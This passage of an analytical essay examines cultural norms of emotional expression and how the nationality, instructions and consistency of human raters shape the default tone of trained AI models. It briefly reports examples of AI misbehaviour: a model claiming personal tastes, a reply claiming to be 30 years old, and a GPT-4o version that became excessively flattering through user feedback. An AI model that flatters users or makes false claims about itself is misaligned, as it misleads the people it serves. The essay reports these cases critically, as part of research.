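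A second study added Colombians and Japanese, and had about 550 participants according to the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023). The Colombians resembled the Mexicans and Chileans. The Japanese expressed pleasant emotions less than the other groups but were more inclined to express guilt and shame. This suggests that Latin Americans tend to maintain relationships by showing affection, and Japanese people by restraint and admitting fault. Research on couples is consistent with this. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* found that Japanese and Belgian partners differed in how much they suppressed emotions during a conflict, and that the difference was larger for disengaging emotions than for engaging ones.

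Latin American expressiveness has limits. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* describes *simpatía*, a value that calls for warmth, affection and easygoing politeness, but also for avoiding behaviour that could cause conflict. A reply that freely voiced irritation would be expressive but would go against this value.

These results seem to conflict with the 32-country survey, in which the United States scored above both Mexico and Brazil, but the two studies measured different things. Five of the seven emotions in the survey were unpleasant, and it covered many kinds of relationship. Salvador and colleagues included friendly feelings and closeness, and asked only about conversations with friends and family. They also asked what people would express, which isn't quite the same as what people think is right. Whether Mexicans are "more expressive" than Americans therefore depends on the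 emotion and the listener.

The Salvador data also give some idea of how much individuals vary. *Expressing Social Emotions* calculates how many points of the six-point scale people would have to use equally often to produce the observed spread of ratings. The result was 4.9 for the Americans and 5.3 for both the Mexicans and the Chileans, so the ratings covered most of the scale in each country. Some of this spread probably comes from combining different situations, but it hardly suggests that people in a country share one standard for how much feeling to show.

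### Rules that come with a job

A user's first conversation with an assistant is closer to one with someone at a service desk than to a talk with family or a chance meeting in the street, and service jobs have their own display rules. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the American sociologist Arlie Hochschild called the work of following these rules *emotional labour*, meaning managing one's feelings to produce a display that an employer pays for. Hochschild studied flight attendants and bill collectors, who worked in the same country but whose jobs required opposite displays. The flight attendants' airline wanted passengers to feel welcome and cared for, while the bill collectors' employers wanted debtors to feel uneasy.

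Hochschild also distinguished *surface acting*, in which workers change only what they show, from *deep acting*, in which they try to feel the emotion they show. Customers may accept a cashier's smile even though they know it's part of the job. People might accept an assistant's enthusiasm in the same way, or they might find it hollow.

A country's average across 21 kinds of relationship may not match what its people expect from a cashier. Someone who never smiles at passers-by might still expect a cashier to smile. Service norms may also be converging, since international chains train staff similarly in many countries. If so, cultural differences could matter less for an AI assistant in a service-like role than the general surveys imply. But customers may tolerate an imported style of service without liking it.

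Businesses have tried to spread service smiling to other cultures. Before the 2018 football World Cup, Niedenthal reports, several Russian organizations and companies coached their employees on when and why people from other cultures smile. Campaigns in Paris encouraged service workers to smile more at tourists. Trainers have taught East Asian business people to smile more widely when dealing with Westerners, and Americans to hold back when travelling to Russia. Niedenthal warns that people are willing to pay for such programmes before there is enough science to support them. The examples also don't show whether visitors felt more welcome or what employees thought of being asked to change.

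The World Cup coaching was also based on the principle that a service should follow its customers' norms, which is an argument against making assistants cheerful by default worldwide. The Russian staff adjusted because their customers came from abroad. By the same principle, an American assistant should adjust to a user in Moscow, probably by being less cheerful.

### Norms in writing

Most of this research concerns faces, whereas assistants mainly write. Cho and colleagues' comparison of American Twitter posts and Chinese Weibo posts is helpful because it examines what people wrote instead of asking them about their norms. The American posts were generally higher in arousal, and arousal also rose faster on Twitter as content became more pleasant or more unpleasant. In the best-fitting model, each step towards more pleasant content raised arousal by 0.18 on Twitter and 0.09 on Weibo, while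 each step towards more unpleasant content raised it by 0.57 and 0.40. The difference between the platforms' slopes was larger for unpleasant content.

The subjects of the posts differed too. Pleasant, high-arousal posts were often about birthdays, prizes and winning on Twitter, and about affectionate bonds, festivals and celebrities on Weibo. Calm, pleasant posts tended to mention relaxing and sleep on Twitter, and family reunions and food on Weibo. This loosely resembles the contrast between disengaging and engaging emotions, although birthdays are usually social events and prizes also matter in China.

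The comparison is limited as evidence of a norm for assistants. The Twitter posts date from 2016 or earlier and the Weibo posts from 2014, and online style changes quickly. The Weibo posts averaged about 57 words and the Twitter posts about 16, so the two groups weren't writing quite the same kind of text. The writers were also addressing friends and followers in public. How someone announces a birthday on social media is weak evidence of how they would want an assistant to answer a private question about a medical test.

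Writers can also show respect without showing feeling. In Japanese, a friend can congratulate someone with a plain "omedetō", while a shop assistant would normally say "omedetō gozaimasu". The longer form is more polite but doesn't express more or less excitement, and a writer can add exclamation marks to either. Korean marks similar distinctions in its verb endings, and French and German speakers have to choose between a familiar and a formal word for "you".

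English has few such devices, and its speakers often signal friendliness through first names, contractions and enthusiasm. An assistant that carried this habit into Japanese could be both too familiar and too excited, and correcting one fault wouldn't correct the other. "I'm SO proud of you!!!" would still be a strong display of feeling with formal verb endings, and a calm message in the plain form could still seem rude to an older stranger. In languages like these, an assistant has to choose between familiar and formal in almost every sentence it addresses to the user.

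## Whether people apply their own norms to an AI

Display rules help people protect their status and keep the peace in a group. An assistant has no status to lose and no group to upset, so people may not hold it to the same rules. Users might also want an assistant to show less feeling than any person would, because they believe it has none. So studies of how people judge one another can't show how they judge an AI's replies.

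The second premise, that people apply their norms of expression to an AI, is also stronger than the argument needs. Suppose people's rules for machines were unrelated to their rules for people but still differed between countries. Raters from different countries would still choose different replies, so it would still matter who the raters were. But nobody could predict their choices from research on smiles or sympathy cards.

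### What people want from an ideal AI

For *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people. In their theory, people with an *independent* view of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and as acting on them, while people with an *interdependent* view see themselves as connected to their surroundings, which also act on them. The researchers expected an independent view to go with a wish to control AI, and an interdependent view with a wish to connect with it. The theory resembles the account of influencing and adjusting by Tsai, who co-wrote the paper.

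In a pilot survey that tested the assumption behind this, 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people saw seven pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows of different sizes between them. They chose the picture closest to their ideal, from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). The averages were 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants.

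The main survey had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six future AI systems, whose uses included managing a home, improving people's well-being and detecting errors on an assembly line. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected to it. They then made nine choices between a more passive and a more active version of their ideal AI. The table gives both ratings and four of the choices.

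| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Chose an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Chose an AI with a personal connection to people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Chose an AI that takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| Chose an AI that behaves differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

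Cultural group accounted for 5% of the variation in the control ratings, 17% in the connection ratings and 33% in the nine choices combined. The Chinese and European American averages for connection were more than one standard deviation apart. In the 2025 meta-analysis, European Americans and East Asians differed by about a third of a standard deviation in how much excitement they ideally wanted to feel. People may therefore differ more in what they want from AI than in what they want to feel, but the AI findings come from one small survey with new questions, which is much weaker evidence than a meta-analysis.

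Chinese respondents in the 32-country survey favoured showing somewhat less feeling than Americans did, but Ge and colleagues' Chinese respondents wanted *more* emotional involvement from AI. These results count against inferring from display rules that Chinese users want a reserved assistant. However, connection is closer to warmth than to arousal, and a calm reply can convey it. For the user who passed an exam, the answers support either of the warm replies over the formal one, but they don't help to choose between the excited reply and the calm one.

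The last row of the table also matters for the default register. If most Chinese users want an AI to adapt its behaviour to the situation, any single manner, even a well-chosen one, might suit them poorly.

The survey has several weaknesses as evidence about assistants. The Chinese participants were younger, more often male and reported higher incomes relative to their country, although the differences remained after Ge and colleagues controlled for these factors. Chinese participants also chose the more active AI more often than the other groups on all nine items. For example, 52% wanted an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, compared with 20% of each American group. Their answers may partly reflect general enthusiasm for advanced AI. Nobody in the study saw a reply from an assistant, and their stated preferences may not predict how they would react to one.

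### Attitudes to chatbots and robots

Chinese and Japanese adults expect to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than American adults do. They are more inclined to attribute human qualities to technology, which accounts for part of the difference. Chinese adults also expect to enjoy talking with a chatbot more than talking with a stranger. But these are expectations about imagined conversations. Japanese and American adults show a similar preference for human company when they consider someone else bonding with a chatbot.

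Posts about real products fit this picture. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed about a million Twitter and Weibo posts from 2017 to 2023. Chinese users tended to discuss these systems as a source of enjoyment and were generally positive, while American users treated them more as tools and had mixed feelings. In both countries, people who saw a system as warm tended to feel positive about it. The two groups may have been discussing different products, since companion chatbots such as Xiaoice have been especially popular in China. Most of the posts also predate today's assistants.

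People may also perceive different amounts of warmth in the same behaviour. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants rated a service robot as warmer and more human-like than American participants did, though no more competent. If this carries over to text, a Chinese user might need less effusive wording than an American to find a reply equally warm. Adding exclamation marks to suit a supposed cultural preference for connection could then easily make an assistant seem too warm.

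The most relevant evidence about norms themselves comes from games played for money. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) had 600 people in Japan play against either a person or an AI agent, and compared them with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study. In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player could then give them both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

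The researchers had predicted that people in both countries would exploit cooperative machines more than cooperative people. Americans cooperated less with the AI than with humans, and they felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt similarly about exploiting either. So whether people extend a social norm to machines may depend on their culture. If norms of expression work the same way, the second premise would hold better in Japan than in the United States, and American raters would be less likely to judge an assistant as they would a person. But fairness with money is very different from a judgement about tone, and these participants were deciding how to treat a machine rather than how it should treat them.

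"East Asian" is too broad a category here too. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes and then rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like). The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Japan and South Korea were in the lower-scoring group with the two Western countries, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between Easterners who humanize machines and Westerners who don't.

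The participants also described in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% the speed of its responses, but only 5.5% mentioned empathy and fewer than 0.5% warmth. When asked directly, however, 78% rated it empathetic. People may notice an assistant's emotional tone without thinking to mention it, so open questions could miss its influence.

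### Emotional support in seven countries

An assistant's register probably matters most in conversations about personal troubles. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025. The share who had used a chatbot for emotional support was 59% in the United Kingdom, 49% in Spain, 32% in the United States, 29% in Italy, 25% in Germany, 21% in the Netherlands and 20% in France. The participants came from an online panel whose mix of ages, education and social status varied by country, so these figures are only a rough guide to national rates.

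The 1,343 users then answered questions about trust and privacy, the benefits of using chatbots this way, and their intention to keep doing so. British and American users were more positive on all three than users in continental Europe, and Dutch users were the least positive. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, but country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the remaining variation. They concluded from this that demographics were the main influence, but that doesn't follow, because most of the remaining variation could come from individual differences the survey didn't capture.

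Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that English speakers may be more enthusiastic because chatbots write more naturally in English. A tone that suited English speakers better would produce the same pattern, as would differences in access to therapy, the stigma of seeking it or concern about privacy. The survey had no questions about tone and included no country in Asia, Africa or Latin America, so it can't separate these explanations.

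Users rated the benefit of expressing their feelings without fear of human judgement 4.10 out of 5 on average, which suggests one reason why people might set aside their usual norms. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it isn't a person may not expect it to follow the rules that a person would. Those rules could still influence what they find comforting in a reply.

### A preference for less human-like replies

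If people wanted assistants to express themselves as people do, they should tend to choose replies that sound human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found a slight preference for the opposite. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said":

HumT = log [ P("He said" or "She said" + text) ÷ P("It said" + text) ]

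A score above zero means the text is more typical of a person. For example, "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below. The measure uses only the first 300 characters of a reply, which gives extra weight to opening pleasantries such as "Happy to help!" Four human annotators largely agreed about which texts sounded human, and their judgements matched the scores reasonably well. The researchers measured warmth in a similar way, by comparing speakers such as "the friend" and "the mentor" with speakers such as "the stranger" and "the examiner".

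They applied these measures to more than 400,000 examples from five datasets, most of which recorded people's choices between replies to the same prompt. The preferred replies were less human-like overall, less warm and more socially distant. The difference was largest in PRISM, a dataset of choices by 1,500 people from 75 countries, where the average HumT scores of preferred and rejected replies differed by 0.04. Because HumT is a natural logarithm, this means the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like.

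Greetings were an exception, with preferred replies 3% *more* human-like, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues also found no significant differences in PRISM preferences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

To test the effect of tone more directly, the researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to sound less human and asked people to compare its replies with the original's on 500 prompts. Participants preferred the less human-like version in 40% of the comparisons and the original in 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some liked the original for being "friendly" and "engaging", while others found it "too friendly". Those who preferred the less human-like version often said it was more concise. Some also objected to insincerity, including one who wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry".

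That objection amounts to a display rule specific to machines, that something without feelings shouldn't claim to have them. The rule would exclude both the excited "I'm SO proud of you!" and the calm "I'm so glad", whatever the norms about excitement in the user's culture. If most people everywhere held it, the second premise would be hard to defend, because raters would be applying a shared rule about AI instead of their own culture's rules about people.

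The evidence may not support a claim this strong. The data were in English, and GPT-2 was trained mostly on American English, so the measure reflects what sounds human to Americans. The researchers didn't report results by country. Race is a poor substitute for country, since Black participants, for example, could come from Nigeria, Britain or the United States, whose norms differ. The survey by Ge and colleagues also suggests that the objection to artificial feelings varies by culture, since 82% of their Chinese respondents wanted an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 24% of European Americans.

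HumT doesn't measure arousal either. The excited and calm replies about the exam both sound like a person talking, so a preference for less human-like text doesn't show which of them users would choose. The preferred and rejected replies also differed in quality. In one example, a user asked an assistant its age. The assistant claimed to be 30 years old in the rejected reply and explained that it was an AI in the preferred one. People may have chosen replies because they were more accurate and informative, rather than because their tone was cooler.

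People seem to prefer replies that express some emotion when the information is roughly the same. For *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, Huang, Xu and Hong (2026) wrote non-emotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional replies to 12 situations, including a job offer, a break-up and a bereavement, keeping the length, facts and amount of advice similar. The 51 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, rated their satisfaction with the non-emotional style at 4.96 on average, the moderate style at 7.98 and the deeply emotional style at 7.96. Opinions of the deeply emotional style varied more. Preferences depended on the situation but not clearly on gender.

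The two results are compatible. Most of the prompts Cheng and colleagues studied weren't about emotional events, and someone who wants help with code has little need for sympathy. Huang and colleagues didn't compare countries, though, and their three levels differed more in empathy than in arousal.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked people from several countries to rate versions of the same assistant reply that differ in emotional arousal. This would be the most direct test of the second premise, and a language model could easily write the replies. The existing evidence for the premise comes from studies that each lack some part of this design.

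In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied live conversations between a chatbot and 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They varied the chatbot's design and sociability independently. The human-like design had a name, a human icon, pauses before replies, colloquial language and emoji. In the human-like sociability condition, the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style; in the other, it kept to facts and the task.

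Overall, the version that was human-like in both ways scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the version that was machine-like in both. The difference was statistically significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. The human-like features didn't increase trust or engagement everywhere, and features that helped in one country could hurt in another. The researchers used a game played for money to check trust and the chat logs to check engagement, so these results don't depend only on how people in each country use rating scales.

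This is good evidence that people in different countries respond differently to the same conversational manner, which is most of what the argument requires. It doesn't show that arousal was responsible, because the researchers combined emoji and informal language with pauses and a name, and warmth with personal questions. They also treated their country comparisons as exploratory, so the findings for any one country need replication.

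*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) varied arousal in synthetic speech. Chinese, Indonesian and Japanese listeners each went through a procedure to find the valence and arousal values at which a voice best conveyed each emotion to them. Most of these values differed from those in the American dataset that the system started with. In blind comparisons, listeners chose speech generated from their individual values 76% of the time, and speech generated from their culture's values about 65% to 70% of the time.

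The Japanese listeners associated unpleasant emotions with lower arousal but needed stronger expressions of pleasant ones to recognize them. The paper attributes both findings to a culture of restraint. Yet a voice assistant for Japan might have to sound livelier to convey happiness when it congratulates someone, the opposite of what the stereotype of restraint suggests. But the listeners were judging how well a voice conveyed an emotion, and they might still think that an assistant should convey less of it.

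## Whose judgements shape an assistant's manner

If people in different countries respond differently to the same manner, it matters whose responses developers train on. The third premise of the argument is that these responses come from few groups. The published record is more mixed than the picture of American raters that critics often have in mind. Developers also use judgements from ordinary users, other AI models and the employees who write the rules.

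### Paid raters

The best-documented rater pool belongs to InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example replies and to rank the model's outputs. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey, which gave these nationalities:

| Nationality | Share of respondents |
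|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% |
| American | 17% |
| Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 5% each |

In a survey this small, 22% is about four people and 17% about three. Roughly half the contractors didn't answer, so the full team may have looked different. Later accounts sometimes omit these caveats. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) puts Filipinos and Bangladeshis at 50% of OpenAI's crowd workers, but in the survey they were 44% of the respondents who worked on one model. The mix also varied between OpenAI's projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 30% of the 21 raters surveyed were Filipino, but the paper describes its raters as more likely to be White and American.

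Describing InstructGPT's raters as American is therefore too simple. It is hard to say how the actual mix of raters affected the model's tone. The large meta-analysis of ideal affect included no South Asian countries, so it cannot be used to predict whether Bangladeshi raters would favour livelier or calmer replies.

OpenAI also selected its contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers, with a flexible cut-off of about 75%. Applicants whose judgements differed a lot from the researchers' were less likely to get the job, whatever their nationality, so contractors from different countries may still have made fairly similar judgements.

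Anthropic's early raters fit the critics' description better. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and added others from the freelance site Upwork. It also tried international Mechanical Turk workers but judged their work lower in quality, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Among the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were White, three were Asian and one was Black. The published results don't include nationality.

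The number of workers matters as much as where they came from. At first, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. In a group that small, a few prolific workers who liked exclamation marks could have noticeably affected the reward model. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) used American crowd workers for safety labels, and its makers warned that these raters might not fully reflect the system's future users.

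These models are now old, and no comparable survey of the raters behind the leading assistants of 2026 appears to be public, so outsiders don't know those raters' nationalities. Human preferences also make up a smaller share of training than they once did. Lambert describes preference training as one of three main stages after pretraining. The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains models on problems whose answers a computer can check. It reduces the raters' influence on a model's mathematics more than on its manner, because no program can check whether a message of condolence is too effusive.

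### The rules that raters follow

Raters' instructions already contain norms of expression. For borderline cases in InstructGPT's final evaluation, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". The rating form also had a box for outputs that would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Raters were thus supposed to apply the display rules of a service job. The instructions also mentioned international users, but the example was about vocabulary (raters shouldn't assume that "football" means the American game).

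Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" meant, but much of its detailed guidance concerned tone. The assistant was always supposed to be "polite" and "friendly", and to help the way a friend or an expert would. It was supposed to show empathy when someone described a difficult personal situation, but answer a practical question concisely. In one example, a user wanted to introduce a new dog to a cat, and Anthropic criticized the reply "They sound like really cute pets! Can you describe them in more detail?" as friendly but indirect. Preferring directness is reasonable for a busy user, but it is also a cultural choice, because in many settings small talk before business is ordinary courtesy.

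The written rules didn't fully control the trained model's manner. Under the guidance, raters were not supposed to reward an assistant for claiming to have a life of its own. Yet the model told a user who asked whether their feet were too big, "I personally LOVE comfy flats and sneakers." It told another user, whose boyfriend was withholding food, that this was "absolutely unacceptable". Anthropic generated 17 replies to each prompt and published the one with the median score, so these replies weren't picked for their exuberance. But the published samples can't show whether this style came from the raters' tastes or from the web text the model had learned from earlier.

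Companies now publish much longer statements of how their assistants should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec called for a default tone that is collegial, conversational and adaptable, with more warmth and some humour in casual chat. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists calm and warmth among the traits the company hopes Claude will have. In it, Anthropic also compares Claude to a good professional who adjusts emotional expression to the context, and expresses concern about flattening the world's diversity.

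The two documents are broadly similar and both favour adapting to context, although Anthropic's mention of calm is closer to a low-arousal positive (LAP) ideal. But what sounds collegial or professional differs between an office in São Paulo and one in Seoul, so the person or model applying the text has to supply a more specific norm.

### Open datasets and public votes

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference dataset that is unusual because it links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had them talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote an opening message, scored up to four replies on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had scored highest.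 The researchers gave them no guidelines about what makes a reply good, so participants' own norms had more room to influence the ratings than those of InstructGPT's contractors did.

The participants were born in 75 countries, but the British and American samples, with 300 people each, made up two-fifths of the total, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the dataset to adapt models to individuals. Kirk and colleagues balanced the rest across world regions but acknowledge that White Western participants still dominate. About 98% of what participants wrote was in English. Someone from Mexico was therefore rating English replies, and may expect a different manner in English than in Spanish. Later collections such as Community Alignment gather choices in several languages.

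PRISM's design also makes it less useful for studying emotional register. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for differences in tone. They also encouraged participants to discuss values and controversies, so the data contain relatively few everyday requests.

PRISM shows that a model's ranking depends on who does the rating. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a great deal.

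Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting one group choose a model for everybody. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to end up with a model they liked less. When only White participants chose, their choice could look good for the population as a whole but leave other participants worse off. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular one in the American sample was the favourite only 45% of the time.

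None of this isolates the effect of tone. Length, formatting, refusals and disclaimers together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered scores, although Cheng and colleagues found that people in the same dataset slightly preferred less human-like replies. Perhaps participants liked it when an assistant admitted to being a machine, but their dislike of replies that avoided the question was stronger.

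Preferences also come from public votes. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies use their rankings in publicity, which gives them a reason to please these voters. Kirk and colleagues say the site draws on narrow communities and on coding and other practical tasks. When they applied the same ranking method to data from the site and from PRISM, GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while open models such as Zephyr did better. They couldn't tell whether the people, the topics or the incentives caused the difference.

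LMArena's voters choose to take part, and their votes don't come with voter profiles like the participant profiles in PRISM. If a lively style wins there, it is hard to tell whether it appeals to Americans, to programmers or to people in general.

### Ordinary users and AI judges

Product feedback could draw on a much wider public than any pool of paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) points out that people in 193 countries could give feedback on ChatGPT as of January 2024. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI uses the answers to train future reward models. Unlike paid raters, these users follow no rulebook and judge replies to their own questions, often in their own languages.

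This is probably the strongest reason to doubt the third premise as a description of today's assistants. But users who can give feedback don't necessarily have influence. Countries with many heavy users will supply more clicks unless a company corrects for this, and people who respond to requests for feedback may differ from those who ignore them. Users can also reward something that is bad for them, as OpenAI found in 2025 when user feedback contributed to an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o.

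Many developers now use AI models instead of people to compare replies. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that this is much cheaper and that early studies found it worked about as well on benchmarks. In *Constitutional AI*, as in character training, a model judges replies against principles that employees have written. If that model has itself been through preference training, the tastes of earlier raters may also influence its verdicts.

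A developer can also ask the public to write the principles. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The trial included people from outside the company, but only from one country.

### When a rater's nationality should matter

Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear what they want raters to do. Raters can act as an *extension* of the designers, supply *evidence* about facts or a community's views, or have *authority* to decide on the public's behalf. The table shows what each role implies for tone, where the relevant evidence is about a community's views.

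| Role | Purpose of a rating | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Apply the designers' view to cases they have no time to judge | People whose judgements match the designers' | Usually as error |
| Evidence about a community | Find out what its members think | A representative sample, or people who know its standards well | As part of the finding |
| Authority | Settle a question for the public | A random, representative group | By a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

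Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly a case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", because they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions in a shared chat room. A rater in Manila who applies the rulebook perfectly should produce the same result as a rater in San Francisco. The large share of Filipino contractors is then not evidence that InstructGPT followed Filipino norms. It may have followed the norms of a research team in California, as applied by people in several countries.

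Rating guidelines don't cover every case. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, so they had considerable room for judgement. A rater choosing between two friendly replies might follow personal taste, or might guess what the researchers or an American customer would like. The Philippines has a large call-centre industry that serves American customers, and some raters may have learned that style of service at work. Coyne warns that vague instructions produce a mix of these approaches, and the recorded choices don't show which one a rater used.

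In Coyne's classification, Anthropic's early project treated raters more as a source of evidence. The company chose them for the quality of their conversations, not for agreeing with its researchers, which they did only about 63% of the time. Nationality matters more when raters serve as evidence, because Americans' choices can be reasonable evidence of what American users like but are much weaker evidence of what users in Jakarta like.

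Coyne says the choice between an excited and a neutral tone is mainly up to the designers, because it has no objectively correct answer and the product is theirs. But Coyne says that whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on what a community believes, so developers should treat ratings as evidence about that community.

These answers are compatible if they apply to different decisions. A company may choose to give its assistant a lively voice, and any competent rater can help with that. But to find out whether the voice is polite in Korean, the company has to ask Koreans, because they know the norms. Screening out those who disagree with the researchers would remove the information the company needs.

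Authority is harder to obtain, because Coyne's conditions are that the raters represent the public and that the designers agree to be bound by the raters' decisions. OpenAI selected forty contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, so they don't represent the public. A company that cited its international workforce as evidence that the world had approved its assistant's manner would be shifting responsibility onto people who had mostly applied the company's rules.

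### Do ratings record real preferences?

All of these roles except extension assume that a rating reflects something the rater believes or wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that it often doesn't. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and call such answers *non-attitudes*. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

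To test this, the researchers looked in PRISM for pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person. Scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. The gap suggests that people with many pairs were much more consistent, and that the median may depend on raters with very few.

One PRISM participant saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. A greeting like this is almost entirely a matter of manner, so the variation makes it harder to treat ratings as a record of settled norms. However, the scores may differ simply because participants rated several opening replies side by side, and the same greeting could seem better beside clumsy replies than beside charming ones.

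Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which the same person gave the same exchange clearly different scores. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot, four to be errors such as careless reading, and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases they selected, not to ratings in general.

Inconsistent raters can also change the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid the problem by selecting raters for those traits.

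That figure concerns harm rather than tone, and nobody has shown that removing such raters produces a better assistant. Preferences about tone could be more stable, since people have judged how others speak to them all their lives. They could also be weaker, because few people have a firm view on how a chatbot should say hello. If raters have no preference between two greetings and choose at random, their nationality will have little effect on the result.

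Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters working under sustained stress may come to prefer replies that validate the user's feelings early and strongly. Suppose such a reply wins half the time when raters are rested and 80% of the time when they are under strain. If strained raters make three in ten of the choices, it wins 59% overall, and collecting more choices under the same conditions won't remove the bias.

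There is a plan to test this hypothesis, but there are no results yet. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, although some of them may also rank replies. If the hypothesis is right, an effusive default could come partly from raters' working conditions, and recruiting raters from more countries wouldn't correct it.

Checks for consistency would also miss differences in how raters understand a question, which matter more for comparisons between cultures. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own meaning consistently. The same could happen with "friendly", which one rater might associate with enthusiasm and another with patience. Unless a company asked raters what they meant, it might conclude from their different scores that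 they wanted different things from an assistant, when they had only understood the question differently.

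## How training can turn mixed preferences into one default

Raters can disagree about tone, and an assistant trained on their choices can still use the same tone almost every time. Two standard formulas explain how. One converts raters' choices into scores, and the other gives the balance that training aims for between scoring high and staying close to the starting model.

### From choices to scores

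Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a score, and that people choose the higher-scoring reply more often as the gap between two scores grows:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) ÷ [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the user's message, y₁ and y₂ are two replies to it, and r(x, y) is the score, or *reward*, of reply y. P is the probability that a rater chooses y₁, and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, raters choose each reply half the time, and with a gap of 1, they choose the one with the higher reward about 73% of the time. Conversely, if a share P of raters chose y₁, the gap is ln[P ÷ (1 − P)], where ln is the natural logarithm.

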